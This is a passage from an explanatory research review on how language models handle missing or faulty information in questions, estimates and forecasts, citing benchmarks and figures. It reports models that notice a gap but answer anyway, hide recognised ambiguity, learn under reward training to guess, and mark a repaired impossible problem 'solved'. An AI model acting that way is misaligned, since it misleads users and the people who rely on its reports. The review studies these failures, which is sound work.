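A model that answers "9 litres" may have overlooked the missing wall area, or it may have noticed the gap and answered anyway. The user sees the same reply in both cases, but a model that overlooks gaps needs to get better at checking questions, while one that notices them needs to act on what it finds.

### Doubts in the working

Reasoning models write out their working, so researchers can check it for signs that a model noticed a gap. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026) did this with two mid-sized open models. The researchers used a model judge to identify any recognition in the working that information was missing, then measured how often the final reply abstained. The questions included maths problems with a premise removed, and history, science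 and medical questions from AbstentionBench.

They also tried a prompt that told the models to check first whether they had all the necessary information, and to say if any was missing. The table shows the results for the questions with missing information.

| Outcome | DeepSeek-R1-Distill 14B | Same, with checking prompt | Qwen3 30B Thinking | Same, with checking prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did not notice, answered | 54.7% | 43.5% | 47.1% | 27.2% |
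| Noticed, answered anyway | 26.7% | 3.8% | 31.8% | 7.0% |
| Noticed, abstained | 18.6% | 52.7% | 21.1% | 65.8% |

Without the checking prompt, the models answered about 60% of the questions in which they had noticed a gap. These cases made up only a third of the wrongly answered questions for the DeepSeek model and two-fifths for Qwen3. In the rest, the judge found no sign that the model had noticed the gap.

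The prompt almost eliminated the cases in which a model noticed the gap and answered anyway, but it helped less with gaps the models overlooked. It also slightly lowered accuracy on complete questions, from 91.8% to 89.1% for the DeepSeek model and from 97.5% to 94.0% for Qwen3.

A sentence of doubt in the working doesn't always mean the model has found a gap. When Kirichenko and colleagues let their judge read the working as well as the final answer, it detected more abstentions on unanswerable questions but also raised more false alarms on answerable ones. This was especially true of the false alarms for s1.1, a model whose training encourages it to criticise itself.

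When models identify a gap, they tend to do so early. Tsvilodub and colleagues marked the sentences that discussed missing information and found that models identified it within about the first quarter of their working. Much of the rest may have been redundant work, such as repeated attempts at a solution.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, interrupted five reasoning models while they worked on faulty maths problems. The prompt forbade extra assumptions and allowed "I don't know" as an answer. The weakest model abstained on 17% of the problems and the best on 54%.

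The models failed either by inventing a fact, such as a $9.99 handling charge for an appliance advertised on television, or by never finishing. One model, asked to calculate with an operation that the problem didn't define, kept returning to the missing definition until it reached the 10,000-token limit.

At each interruption, the researchers asked for an immediate answer. In more than half of the cases where a model would otherwise never have finished, it correctly said "I don't know" at least once. This also happened in a notable share of the cases with an invented fact. When the researchers asked why the problem was unanswerable, the models often explained the fault correctly.

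The study's title seems too strong, however. Asking why a problem is unanswerable reveals that it is, which would prompt anyone to look for the fault. A model given many chances to say "I don't know" is also likely to say it at least once. Liu and colleagues found that "I don't know" came up less often, and with lower confidence, when a model later failed than when it later abstained. Many of these models may have detected signs of a gap without ever becoming confident that there was one.

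### Judging a question and answering it

Many models don't show their reasoning, so Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, compared replies to two prompts. They used 1,000 factual questions, of which 575 were ambiguous, such as "Who was the president?" with no year. In one prompt they asked ten models whether each question was ambiguous, and in the other they asked the same models to answer it. The table shows the results for five of the models.

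| Model | Called ambiguous questions ambiguous | Called clear questions ambiguous | Asked for clarification when answering ambiguous questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80.3% | 61.9% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5% | 51.8% | 0.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.7% | 61.6% | 4.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8% | 30.4% | 2.3% |
| GPT-4 | 15.0% | 5.9% | 0.5% |

GPT-4.1 called three-quarters of the ambiguous questions ambiguous but asked for clarification on only about 2 of the 575. Su and Cardie conclude that models recognise ambiguity and don't reveal it. But GPT-4.1 also called half of the clear questions ambiguous, so the models recognised ambiguity less well than the first column suggests. If GPT-4.1 had asked for clarification whenever it judged a question ambiguous, it would have asked needlessly about half of the clear ones.

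The method may also understate how much the models revealed. It counted clarifying questions, refusals and answers, but had no separate category for answers that stated which interpretation they assumed. *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?* (2026) checked whether incorrect answers to unanswerable questions mentioned the problem. The share that did ranged from 42% for Phi to 70% for Claude. An answer such as "about 9 litres, though I don't know your wall area" at least warns the user.

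Su and Cardie also gave the models Wikipedia passages along with the questions. This made clarifying questions even rarer, and Claude 3.5 Haiku's rate on ambiguous questions fell from 4.9% to 2.4%. Having a passage to read seems to make models treat a question as answerable, even though an article about one president can't show which president the user meant. A chatbot that finds a page about typical living rooms could likewise answer without asking about the user's own.

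### Confidence measures something else

A developer might try to catch these cases by having the model withhold low-confidence answers. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (Wagner, 2026) shows why this works badly. Wagner gave five small open models, with 2 to 14 billion parameters, a mix of answerable and unanswerable questions and recorded two signals for each question.

One signal was the model's confidence in its answer, calculated from the probabilities it gave to the words it wrote. The other came from the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. Wagner trained a probe, a simple classifier, to use the activations at the end of a question to predict whether the question was answerable. The table shows the average scores for the smallest model, Gemma 2 2B, on scales where zero is roughly the middle.

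| Type of question | Confidence in the answer | Answerability according to the probe |
|---|---|---|
| Answerable, answered correctly | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Answerable, answered wrongly | −0.23 | 0.86 |
| Unanswerable | −0.05 | −0.90 |

Confidence was much higher for correct answers than for wrong ones, but about the same for wrong answers and answers to unanswerable questions. The probe clearly separated unanswerable questions from the rest but hardly distinguished correct answers from wrong ones.

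The other models showed the same pattern. Wagner measured how well confidence and the probes separated answerable from unanswerable questions using the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen answerable question scores higher than a randomly chosen unanswerable one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Confidence scored between 0.54 and 0.67, and the probes scored between 0.97 and 0.99.

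In the paint question, for example, a model's answer can pass a confidence threshold because the model assigns high confidence to the division, even though it has no basis for the wall area.

A stricter threshold would stop more of these answers, but it would also stop many correct ones. Wagner looked for thresholds that let through at most 15% of the answers to unanswerable questions and at most half of the wrong answers to answerable ones. With Llama 3.1 8B, a confidence threshold that met both limits kept only 5 of 16 correct answers, while separate thresholds for confidence and answerability kept 12. The numbers are very small but fit the pattern in the table.

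The probes' near-perfect scores were largely due to the choice of questions. Many of the unanswerable questions were philosophical, and a classifier that used only the words in the question scored 0.87 without a language model. Wagner therefore repeated the test with real questions from Reddit, some of which rested on a false assumption. The probes now scored 0.69 to 0.73, the word-based classifier 0.59 and confidence 0.50 to 0.58. The activations still held more information than confidence, but much less than the first test suggested.

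Neither set of questions was made by removing a number from a problem. Liu and colleagues trained similar probes on maths problems, including many with missing information. The probes' accuracy rose as the model worked through a problem and mostly exceeded 80% by the end, compared with 50% for guessing.

A probe can also find information that the model never uses. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a more direct test on two small models. The researchers found a pattern of activations linked to abstention and could control whether the models abstained by strengthening or weakening it, which suggests that such signals can affect behaviour. The patterns for ambiguous questions and for gaps in a model's knowledge partly overlapped. The researchers checked only whether the models abstained, not whether the altered replies were correct or fluent.

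Simply telling a model to check a question's premises may not make good use of this information. With an ordinary prompt, Llama 3.1 8B never disputed the false assumptions in the Reddit questions. When Wagner told it to point out any false assumption, it disputed 74% of the false assumptions but also objected to 57% of the sound questions. When Wagner gave the instruction only for questions that the probe flagged, the rates were 42% and 14%.

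Gu and colleagues' checking prompt did far less damage. This is probably because a careful reader can tell from the problem alone that a premise is missing, whereas recognising a false assumption often takes knowledge that a small model lacks. An instruction can make a model more willing to object, but it doesn't supply that knowledge.

### What the training rewards

A common explanation is that training rewards models for answering anyway. In answer-only reinforcement learning, a guess with probability p of being right earns an average reward of p, while "I don't know" earns nothing, so even a guess with a 1% chance of being right is better than abstaining. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) argues that models learn from this to produce a number every time, and that the habit carries over to questions they should decline.

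*The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* tested this on four small models before and after such training on about 40,000 competition maths problems. The prompts included an instruction to write "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote this on 30% of the unanswerable problems from UMWP before training and 8% afterwards. After training, the other three models wrote it on 1% or less.

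The researchers then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions, for which only "I don't know" earned a reward. On UMWP, this raised the rate of "I don't know" from 8% to 85% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and from 0% to 79% for Llama 3.1 8B. A model with 1.5 billion parameters barely improved until the share of unanswerable problems reached 30%.

A short calculation shows why a small share can be enough. Suppose a problem is unanswerable with probability u, and the model solves answerable problems with probability p. Saying "I don't know" scores u on average, and answering scores (1 − u) × p. If u is 10% and p is 50%, answering scores 0.45 and saying "I don't know" scores 0.1, so refusing everything would be a bad policy. The model can do better only by learning which problems are faulty.

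The same calculation suggests a side effect. With u still at 10%, "I don't know" earns more than an answer on any problem the model would solve less than one time in nine, even if nothing looks wrong with it. If half the problems are unanswerable and the model can't tell which, it does best by refusing every problem. Accuracy did fall in the experiments. With 10% unanswerable problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct dropped from 90% to 85% on GSM8K and from 57% to 50% on a set of 40 competition problems. With 50% unanswerable, Llama 3.1 8B's average accuracy on answerable problems dropped from 36% to 25%.

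Some of the training data was also wrong. OpenAI's o3-mini wrote the unanswerable versions, and when two of the researchers checked a sample, about 13% of its changes were faulty. The models may therefore have earned some rewards for declining problems that they could have solved. The only reply they learned for a missing premise was "I don't know", which would not help anyone buy paint. (Training a model to ask for the fact or give a formula takes a more elaborate reward.)

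Kirichenko and colleagues examined the more typical training process of Tülu 3, a family of models whose developers published a version from each stage. The process starts from a base model, which can only continue text. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates example replies. In preference tuning, it then learns which of two replies is better. Last, reinforcement learning rewards answers that a program can check. The table shows averages over all of AbstentionBench.

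| Stage | 8B model: abstained when it should | 8B model: correct answers | 70B model: abstained when it should | 70B model: correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 44% | 42% | 49% | 50% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 43% | 65% | 57% | 70% |
| Preference tuning | 53% | 74% | 67% | 79% |
| Reinforcement learning | 51% | 75% | 66% | 79% |

Reinforcement learning lowered abstention here too, but only by one or two percentage points. The 8B model's abstention rate on questions whose context lacks a necessary fact had already fallen sharply during supervised fine-tuning. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that the fine-tuning examples included few questions of this kind. A model trained on thousands of questions, nearly all followed by an answer, could learn to answer every question without being rewarded for it.

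The averages may also make the earlier stages look better than they were. Tülu's training data included examples from the same collection as some of the test questions, so part of the improvement could come from familiarity with that collection.

A model trained by imitation can also pick up the habits of a model that learned from rewards. In AbstentionBench, the two models that abstained less after reasoning training had learned by copying written-out reasoning, not through reinforcement learning of their own. Tsvilodub and colleagues found a similar difference in six pairs of models. The instruction-trained versions were generally better at abstaining than at answering, while the reasoning versions were better at answering.

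Reinforcement learning doesn't necessarily have this effect. Gu and colleagues also trained their two models with rewards for abstaining when a premise was missing and for solving complete problems. Abstention rose from 18.6% to 52.7% for the DeepSeek model and from 21.1% to 63.6% for Qwen3. Both models also noticed more gaps, so rewards seem to affect both how carefully a model checks a question and what it does afterwards.

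These experiments are strong evidence that training matters, but reinforcement learning on maths can't be the whole explanation. GPT-4o isn't a reasoning model, yet it often failed to abstain when Fan and colleagues removed one number. Su and Cardie suggest that models learn to hide their doubts because human raters prefer direct answers. However, preference tuning raised Tülu's average abstention rate by 10 points at both model sizes, which counts against this explanation, at least for the preferences that Tülu learned from. Benchmarks that reward guessing may also influence developers.

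### Repairing the question

Some of these answers may be attempts to be helpful. A student who finds a misprint in an exam will often work out what the examiner meant and solve that problem instead. A model trained on exam questions could do the same.

*Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (Yang and Wang, 2026) gives good evidence of this in recent models. It uses 30 pairs of mechanics problems. In each pair, one version is sound and the other is impossible because a figure or assumption has been changed. In one pair, a beam rests on a bed that can push it up but can't hold it down. The other data imply that the beam's left end lifts by 3.49 millimetres, but in the impossible version a gauge shows that this end has moved down by 2.84 millimetres.

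Each reply had to end with the status "solved" or "cannot solve". GPT-6-Astra, GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 each rejected all 30 impossible problems. Claude Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5 together failed to reject 12 of 90. In 11 of those 12 replies, the model stated the flaw, solved a corrected problem and still reported the original as "solved". Eight of the 11 concerned the beam, where the models ignored the gauge.

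If these models were repairing the problem, different labels might change what they report. Yang and Wang replaced "cannot solve" with "flawed" and asked for the type of defect and a reason. Opus 5 then rejected all 30 impossible problems, compared with 12 in a new run with the old labels. It may have avoided "cannot solve" because it had solved a repaired version of the problem.

But the labels probably did more than that. With the new labels, the older Opus 4.8 rejected 30 problems, up from 9. Most of its earlier failures hadn't mentioned the flaw, so the new labels seem to have prompted it to check. It also solved fewer of the sound problems, 19 instead of 24. The size of the effect is uncertain, because Opus 5's rejections had already varied with the old labels, from 23 to 26 to 29 in three earlier runs.

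Other models' failures don't look like repair. On 14 of the 30 impossible problems, Claude Sonnet 5 drew the wrong conclusion from a check that should have revealed the flaw. Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly didn't check.

Researchers in mathematics education have found repairs in simpler problems too. *Large Language Models Don't Make Sense of Word Problems* (2025) reports that five models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5, declined about a third of the nonsensical school problems they were given. When the nonsense was subtle, GPT-5 dealt with the flaw and still gave a correct answer in 24% of cases.

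Repair is a less convincing explanation when the prompt rules it out. Liu and colleagues told their models not to add assumptions, and most still failed to abstain on more than half of the problems. Those were small models from 2025, and their failures fit the training explanation better. The two explanations can both be true, because a model could learn to repair questions from training on problems that always have an answer.

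Most of the flaws that Yang and Wang used were contradictions, which are easier to repair than missing facts. If a model ignores the faulty gauge, the remaining data determine how the beam moves. By contrast, nothing in the paint question determines the wall area, so the model can repair the question only by assuming an area, whether or not it says so.

Software may miss even an openly stated assumption. In five of the 11 mechanics problems that the model repaired, it disclosed the repair only in the text, where a person could have seen it. Software that read only the structured answer would have received a set of numbers marked "solved".

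## How good are the numbers when models do estimate?

Stating an assumption doesn't make a number accurate. If a user needs 11 litres of paint and would have guessed 10, a chatbot's "about 9 litres" is worse than no number. Researchers have compared models' estimates with small samples of real data and with professional forecasters, and have checked how often models' ranges contain the true value, but they have rarely compared the estimates with ordinary users' guesses.

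### Worth about five samples

A fair test needs quantities that researchers can calculate but that a model is unlikely to have read. *OPENESTIMATE* (Renda, Ross and colleagues, 2025) derives 178 of them from three datasets: salaries from the jobs site Glassdoor, company finances from PitchBook, and the US health survey NHANES. Most are averages for a group defined by up to three randomly chosen conditions, such as the average weight of US adults who have diabetes, take medication for depression and have cholesterol above a given level. A model could work towards that figure from what it knows about weight and diabetes.

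Six models from 2025 or earlier gave each estimate as a probability distribution, such as a normal distribution centred on 90 kilograms with a standard deviation of 5. Renda and colleagues compared the centre of each distribution with the average of a few random cases, such as five patients. Most models' average errors were no smaller than those of a five-case sample, and some were clearly larger.

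The table shows how often OpenAI's o4-mini came closer to the truth than a sample did, first on its own and then when the researchers combined its estimate with the same sample.

| Data | Estimate beat 5 cases | Estimate beat 30 cases | Estimate plus 5 cases beat the 5 cases alone | Estimate plus 30 cases beat the 30 cases alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salaries | 37.0% | 8.7% | 71.4% | 70.5% |
| Company finances | 50.8% | 50.8% | 69.6% | 81.6% |
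| Health | 74.3% | 37.8% | 70.4% | 50.4% |

The model did best on health, where it beat a sample of five real patients about three-quarters of the time. On company finances, it did equally well against samples of 5 and 30 companies, perhaps because a few very large companies can distort the average of either sample.

Even a poor estimate can improve a small sample. For normal distributions, the combined estimate is

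(m/s² + n × x/d²) / (1/s² + n/d²)

where m is the model's estimate, s its standard deviation, x the average of the n sampled cases and d the standard deviation between individual cases. Suppose the model's estimate is 90 kilograms with a standard deviation of 5, while five patients average 80 and patients typically differ by 20. The combined estimate is 87.6 kilograms. With 30 patients it would be 83.5, because a larger sample gets more weight.

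The win rates don't measure how much the combination helps, since a tiny improvement counts as a win. On salaries, combining o4-mini's estimate with a sample of 30 improved on the sample alone about 70% of the time, although the estimate by itself was rarely closer than the sample. Many of those improvements were probably small.

The formula also shows why a model's confidence matters. If the model had given a standard deviation of 2 kilograms instead of 5, the same 30 patients would have moved the estimate only to 87.7. Some of the distributions were too narrow. On company finances, even the best models needed three standard deviations on either side of the centre to cover 80% of the true values, while a well-calibrated normal distribution would need only 1.3. Wider distributions went with larger errors on the health questions, but not reliably on the other two datasets, so a user couldn't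 count on a narrow range to mean a good estimate. Changing the prompt, the sampling settings or the way of asking for the distribution made little difference.

### Newer models

Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, put 400 similar questions to eleven models, including several from late 2025. The stronger models were much more accurate. The median error was about 23% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 16% to 21% for Gemini 3 Pro, compared with about 90% for Claude Haiku 4.5. An error of 23% on a 9-litre job is about two litres, which may be good enough for a first estimate of the cost.

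The models' ranges were far worse than their point estimates. Ranges that should have contained the true value 95% of the time did so only 9% to 44% of the time, depending on the model and how long it reasoned. More reasoning didn't consistently help.

The models also systematically underestimated percentages from the US health survey. Their median answer was 18%, while the true median was 40%. Renda and colleagues had found that estimates tended to be too high, so shifting every estimate in one direction wouldn't be a safe correction.

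Some replies contained no usable number, mostly because the model asked for clarification or refused to estimate. Hobor and colleagues counted these replies as invalid, although they accept that asking or refusing is appropriate when a model has little confidence. Not giving a number can also make a model look more accurate. With little reasoning, Gemini 3 Pro gave no valid answer to 21.5% of the questions and had a median error of 15.9%. With more reasoning, it answered every question and its median error rose to 20.9%. Hobor and colleagues think it had skipped harder questions when it used little reasoning.

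Letting models search the web made their estimates worse overall in a small experiment. It raised the median error by 140% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and by 77% for Gemini 3 Pro, while GPT-5.2 seemed to improve. The exact statistics the models were estimating don't appear in published sources, so a search may have turned up a similar figure for a different group. Similarly, a system that searches for "average living room wall area" could use a figure from the wrong country.

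Models gave better ranges when forecasting numbers in the news. *QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) let models search news articles before giving 90% ranges for 1,000 quantities, such as the 2025 shortfall in the world's silver supply. Of the eleven models, the best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, gave ranges that contained the true value 79.1% of the time, compared with 61.5% for the worst, DeepSeek v3.2. Newer models generally did better than older ones from the same company.

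The prompts asked those models for a 90% range. When Qin and Andriushchenko asked for a range without naming a level, GPT-5.4's coverage fell from 75% to 68%. Most people who ask about paint don't specify a confidence level either, so they may get a narrower range than they would want.

The accuracy of the ranges also depends on the subject. In *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?* (2026), three models estimated how strongly various measurements predict an outcome. Their 95% ranges contained 90% to 100% of the true values in a diabetes dataset and 10% to 40% in a breast cancer dataset, though each dataset had only ten values to estimate. In *Algorithmic Blindness in Large Language Models* (2026), eight models predicted how well algorithms would perform, and seven of them gave ranges that contained the truth less often than randomly chosen ranges did. GPT-5's ranges contained it 15.4% of the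 time, compared with 36.5% for the random ranges.

### Why asking for more certainty doesn't help

Someone who distrusts a 90% range could ask for a 99% range, which should be wider. *LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) tested this with FermiEval, a set of estimation questions from a US school science competition. One question asks how many pennies it would take to cover Pennsylvania (about 10¹³). The models gave a range between two whole powers of ten, such as 10¹² to 10¹⁴.

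On average, the 99% ranges contained the answer only 65% of the time. For GPT-4o-mini, coverage hardly depended on the level that the researchers requested:

| Requested level | Ranges that contained the answer | Prediction if the model considers 65% of the possibilities | Ranges built from the model's probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 63% | 59% | 85% |
| 95% | 59% | 62% | 89% |
| 99% | 64% | 64% | 90% |

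Epstein and colleagues explain the plateau with a "perception tunnel". In their account, a model's knowledge implies a wide distribution of possible answers, but each reply draws on only one slice of it, containing a share β of the total probability, and treats that slice as the whole distribution. A 99% range then covers 99% of the slice, or 0.99 × β of the full distribution, so coverage can never exceed β, whatever confidence level the user requests.

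The third column applies this with β = 0.65 and comes close to the observed rates. A simpler explanation, that the model writes nearly the same range whatever level it is asked for, would also come close. Using whole powers of ten may contribute, because the smallest possible change to a range is then a factor of ten.

The theory also suggests a remedy, which is to ask the same question many times, since different replies would reveal different slices of the model's full distribution. A developer could then take a low percentile of the ranges' lower ends and a high percentile of their upper ends. Epstein and colleagues prove that this recovers the right range if the theory is correct. It would still fail if the full distribution were centred on the wrong value.

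For the last column, the researchers built ranges from the probabilities GPT-4o-mini gave to each possible power of ten, instead of using the range it wrote. They included the most likely powers until their total probability passed the requested level. Coverage rose to between 85% and 90%, so the probabilities reflected much more doubt than the written ranges. However, the new ranges could be needlessly wide, and at the 90% level they scored worse than the written ones on a measure that also penalises width.

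### Correcting the ranges afterwards

A more reliable correction, called conformal prediction, uses the model's past mistakes to decide how much to widen its ranges. To get 95% ranges, a developer would proceed as follows:

1. Ask the model for 95% ranges on n questions with known answers.
2. For each question, measure how far the true value lies outside the range. If it lies inside, the result is negative.
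3. Sort the n results from smallest to largest and take the one at position 0.95 × (n + 1), rounded up.
4. Move both ends of every new range outwards by that amount.

Suppose a paint shop has a chatbot's 95% ranges for the wall area of 19 living rooms that it later measured. When the misses are ranked from smallest to largest, the position to use is 0.95 × (19 + 1) = 19, which is the largest miss. If that room had 14 square metres more wall than the top of its range, the shop widens every new range by 14 square metres at each end. A range of 40 to 50 square metres becomes 26 to 64, and the paint estimate changes from 8 to 10 litres to about 5 to 13.

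The method makes no assumption about how the model produces its ranges. It guarantees at least 95% coverage on average if the new cases come from the same source as the old ones. Epstein and colleagues calculated the correction from 500 questions and tested it on 500 others from the same competition. The corrected ranges had coverage close to every requested level.

Hobor and colleagues also got close to 95% in most cases, using a version that widens each range in proportion to its original width. They say the ranges had to become two to five times as wide, but their formula adds two to five full widths on each side of the estimate, which would make the ranges four to ten times as wide.

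This is hard to apply to a chatbot for the general public. The paint shop can collect measurements of living rooms, but nobody has a set of past answers that resembles everything people ask a chatbot. The guarantee also holds only on average across all cases, so the ranges could cover nearly every ordinary room and miss most converted barns. And the correction doesn't make the estimate itself more accurate, so a user may learn only that it is very uncertain.

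### Averaging and other estimation methods

If one estimate is unreliable, a developer might ask the model thirty times and average the answers. This works well when the errors are independent and the estimates are as likely to be too high as too low. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) tested this in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, using 2.5 million answers from 15 open models (3 to 72 billion parameters) to 529 Fermi problems. The models wrote out brief reasoning, but none used a reasoning mode.

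Single answers were poor. Depending on the model, 12% to 34% were within a factor of about three of the truth, and 30% to 63% were off by a factor of more than 100. Every model tended to overestimate small quantities and underestimate large ones. The typical model switched from overestimating to underestimating at around two million.

Fortuna and Bertalanič divided each error into parts, measured in powers of ten:

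error = μ + c + u

Here μ is the model's average error over all questions, c is the additional error shared by all its answers to one question, and u is the part that varies from one answer to the next. Averaging a model's answers to the same question reduces only u. In the typical model, c accounted for 90.6% of the variation in errors, so averaging could remove little of it.

A standard formula from survey research shows how little. If ρ is the share of the variation that comes from c, then N answers are worth as much as

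N / (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

independent ones. With ρ = 0.906, thirty answers are worth 1.1. Averaging thirty answers reduced the typical model's error by 1.7%, whereas answers that were unbiased on each question would have reduced it by 74% to 79%.

In the paint example, a model that assumes a living room with 45 square metres of wall will probably assume a similar room on every attempt. A user with 70 square metres of wall would get an estimate of about 9 litres whether they took one answer or the average of thirty.

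Other methods did little better:

| Method | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Five copies of a model debate for three rounds | One copy | Error 2.1% lower |
| Average of five different models of similar accuracy | Average of copies of each model | Error 6.6% lower |
| A different template for splitting the problem for each model | The usual prompt | Error 4.6% lower, possibly by chance |
| The model lists factors and a program multiplies them | The usual prompt | Error much higher |

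Debate between copies of the same model made their answers agree more but not much more accurate. By the third round, for most models, at least three of the five copies gave the same number on at least half of the questions. Copies that revised their answers without seeing any other copy's answer improved at least as much.

Mixing different models helped more because their errors overlapped less, but no mixture significantly outperformed copies of the most accurate model. If a developer has one clearly better model, using only that model is simpler and at least as good.

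Splitting a quantity into parts, as Fermi estimation does, can make estimates worse, as the last row of the table shows. When the models only had to list the factors and a program did the multiplication, the share of answers wrong by a factor of more than 100 rose from 51.5% to 66.9%. Fortuna and Bertalanič suggest that several wrong factors can multiply to a result much further off than a single wrong guess. Splitting helps only if the model chooses the right parts and knows roughly how large they are. Both conditions hold for paint, since the formula is well known and rooms have familiar sizes.

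Averaging did help in one case, reducing the error of gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, by 21.7% on 15 questions about the number of objects in a container. A model's answers to the same question varied more on this set, so there was more variation for averaging to remove. Larger models and reasoning models could also behave differently, so these results may not hold for the best models of late 2026.

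### Against professional forecasters

The strongest results for AI estimates come from forecasting tournaments, where nobody can know the answer in advance. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares ten professional forecasters with the ten best bots on the forecasting site Metaculus. The professionals' combined forecast beat the bots' by an average of 0.26 points per question, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.935).

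On a yes-or-no question, the score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probabilities the two teams gave to the actual outcome. A gap of 0.26 points is like giving 69.8% to something that happened, when the professionals gave it 70%. In the second quarter of 2025 the gap was 20 points, which is like giving it 57%. The gap had already fallen to 1.25 points by the spring of 2026.

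A statistical tie doesn't prove that the two sides are equally good, and four of the ten professionals still scored higher than every individual bot. The bots are also more elaborate than an ordinary chatbot; many search for news, make several forecasts and combine them. Combining more forecasts doesn't always help, though. A team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12 points, which fits Fortuna and Bertalanič's finding that a mixture's error depends mostly on its members' accuracy.

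There is some dispute about how far AI has caught up with superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of accurate predictions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* challenges the finding of the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. It argues that an AI system that follows market prices will overreact to news whenever the markets do. It also cites the large leads that Metaculus's professionals used to have over AI, but those had disappeared by 2026. Good Judgment sells forecasts by superforecasters, so it has an interest in the answer.

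### Estimating for a particular user

In all these tests, the researchers decided what the question meant and compared the answers with a single true value. They didn't check whether a model chose a sensible assumption for the person asking.

Renda and colleagues told models to express their uncertainty about a group's average and to leave out the variation between individuals. In the paint question, most of the uncertainty comes from that variation. Suppose a model estimates that the average living room has 45 square metres of wall, with a standard deviation of 2, while individual rooms vary around the average with a standard deviation of about 11. The 95% range is then 8.2 to 9.8 litres for the average room, but roughly 5 to 13 litres for the user's own room. A model that gave the first range could score very well on OpenEstimate and still leave many users with too little paint.

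Qin and Andriushchenko include one reply that comes closer to what a user needs. When they asked GPT-5.1 to forecast Montreal's population in 2027, it gave 4.76 million with a range of 4.52 to 4.96 million, said this was for the metropolitan area, and offered a separate estimate for the city. The paper presents this reply as an example of a model giving a range without being told to. Its benchmark scores how often ranges contain the true value, how wide they are and how far they miss, but not whether the model tells the user which reading of the question it assumed.

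The best assumption may also depend on clues in the conversation. A user who mentions a studio flat probably has less wall than average, and one who complains about heating a room with four-metre ceilings probably has more. To test whether models use such clues, researchers would need conversations with real users and measurements of their walls.

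## Can models ask for the right missing fact, and what do their questions cost?

A system that can't estimate a quantity well can ask the user for the missing fact. In the paint question, the obvious missing fact is the wall area. But a delivery schedule can depend on hundreds of facts, and a system that asks about the wrong ones wastes the user's time and still produces a bad plan.

### Solving a problem and finding its gap

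In QuestBench, Li and colleagues gave models problems, most of which lacked exactly one necessary fact, and a list of questions to choose from. A choice was correct if the answer to that question would give the model enough information to solve the problem.

The logic problems consist of rules about an imaginary person called Alice. A very simple one might include the fact that Alice is smart and two rules: if she is smart and kind, she is pleasant, and if she is pleasant, she is kind. To find out whether Alice is pleasant, the model should ask whether she is kind. If she is, the first rule makes her pleasant, and if she isn't, the second rule means she can't be pleasant. The real problems average about 38 properties and 48 rules.

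In the planning problems, the model has to find the shortest way to rearrange some blocks without knowing exactly how they are stacked. For example, if block b has to move, it matters whether block d is on top of it. Some of these problems need no question, and for those the model should choose the option of not asking one.

The table shows how often four of the models chose correctly without worked examples or an instruction to reason step by step. The last row is for a simple search program.

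| Model | School maths | Logic | Planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 91% | 50% | 42% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 85% | 37% | 47% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 91% | 30% | 8% |
| GPT-4o | 87% | 27% | 24% |
| Search program, up to 10 steps | 100% | 99.8% | 94% |

Li and colleagues checked whether the models asked the wrong questions because they couldn't do the logic and planning. They restored the missing facts, asked the models to solve the complete problems, and rescored the models' questions on only the problems the models had solved. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking's planning score rose from 47% to 54%, the highest of any model, and its logic score stayed at 37%. Li and colleagues conclude that being able to solve a problem may be necessary for asking the right question but isn't sufficient.

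The logic results are weaker evidence for this than they seem. Each completed logic problem has a true-or-false answer, and a problem counted as solved if the model solved just one of its possible completed versions. Even Gemma 2 2B, a tiny model that chose the right question 0.1% of the time, was counted as solving 1,101 of the 1,150 problems. The planning results are more convincing because a correct plan is much harder to guess. GPT-4o chose the right question for only a third of the planning problems it could solve.

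Asking also takes a different kind of reasoning. A model can solve a complete problem by working forwards from the known facts, but to find a missing fact it has to work backwards from the answer to the facts that could determine it, and check that a fact would settle the problem whatever its value. On the logic problems, accuracy fell somewhat as this backward search became longer, so the models may have been searching in a similar way. On the planning problems, the length of the search hardly mattered, and some models did worse mainly where random guessing would also have taken more tries. The models also rarely expressed doubt about the planning problems, even when Li and colleagues offered "not sure" as an option.

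All these models date from 2024 or early 2025. Newer ones have mastered the school problems, even with several quantities missing, but they still have trouble when many facts could be missing and only a few matter.

### Facts that change the plan

QuestBench treats a fact as either sufficient or not, while *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) measures how much each fact matters. Its test, Ask2Decide, has 43 planning tasks, such as routing vans and assigning nurses. An AI agent receives a request and the organisation's records. An operator, played by a person or a language model, knows several facts that the records lack, such as a 10:00 return deadline for vehicle 1. The agent can ask about them before it submits a plan, but the operator sends at most 15 messages.

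Each task is an optimisation problem, so a solver can find the best plan and score any other plan against it. An unworkable plan has a loss of 1. For other plans, the loss is the extra cost as a share of the best plan's cost, up to a maximum of 1. The regret of a hidden fact is

Δ = minₓ max{L(x, without the fact), L(x, with the fact)}

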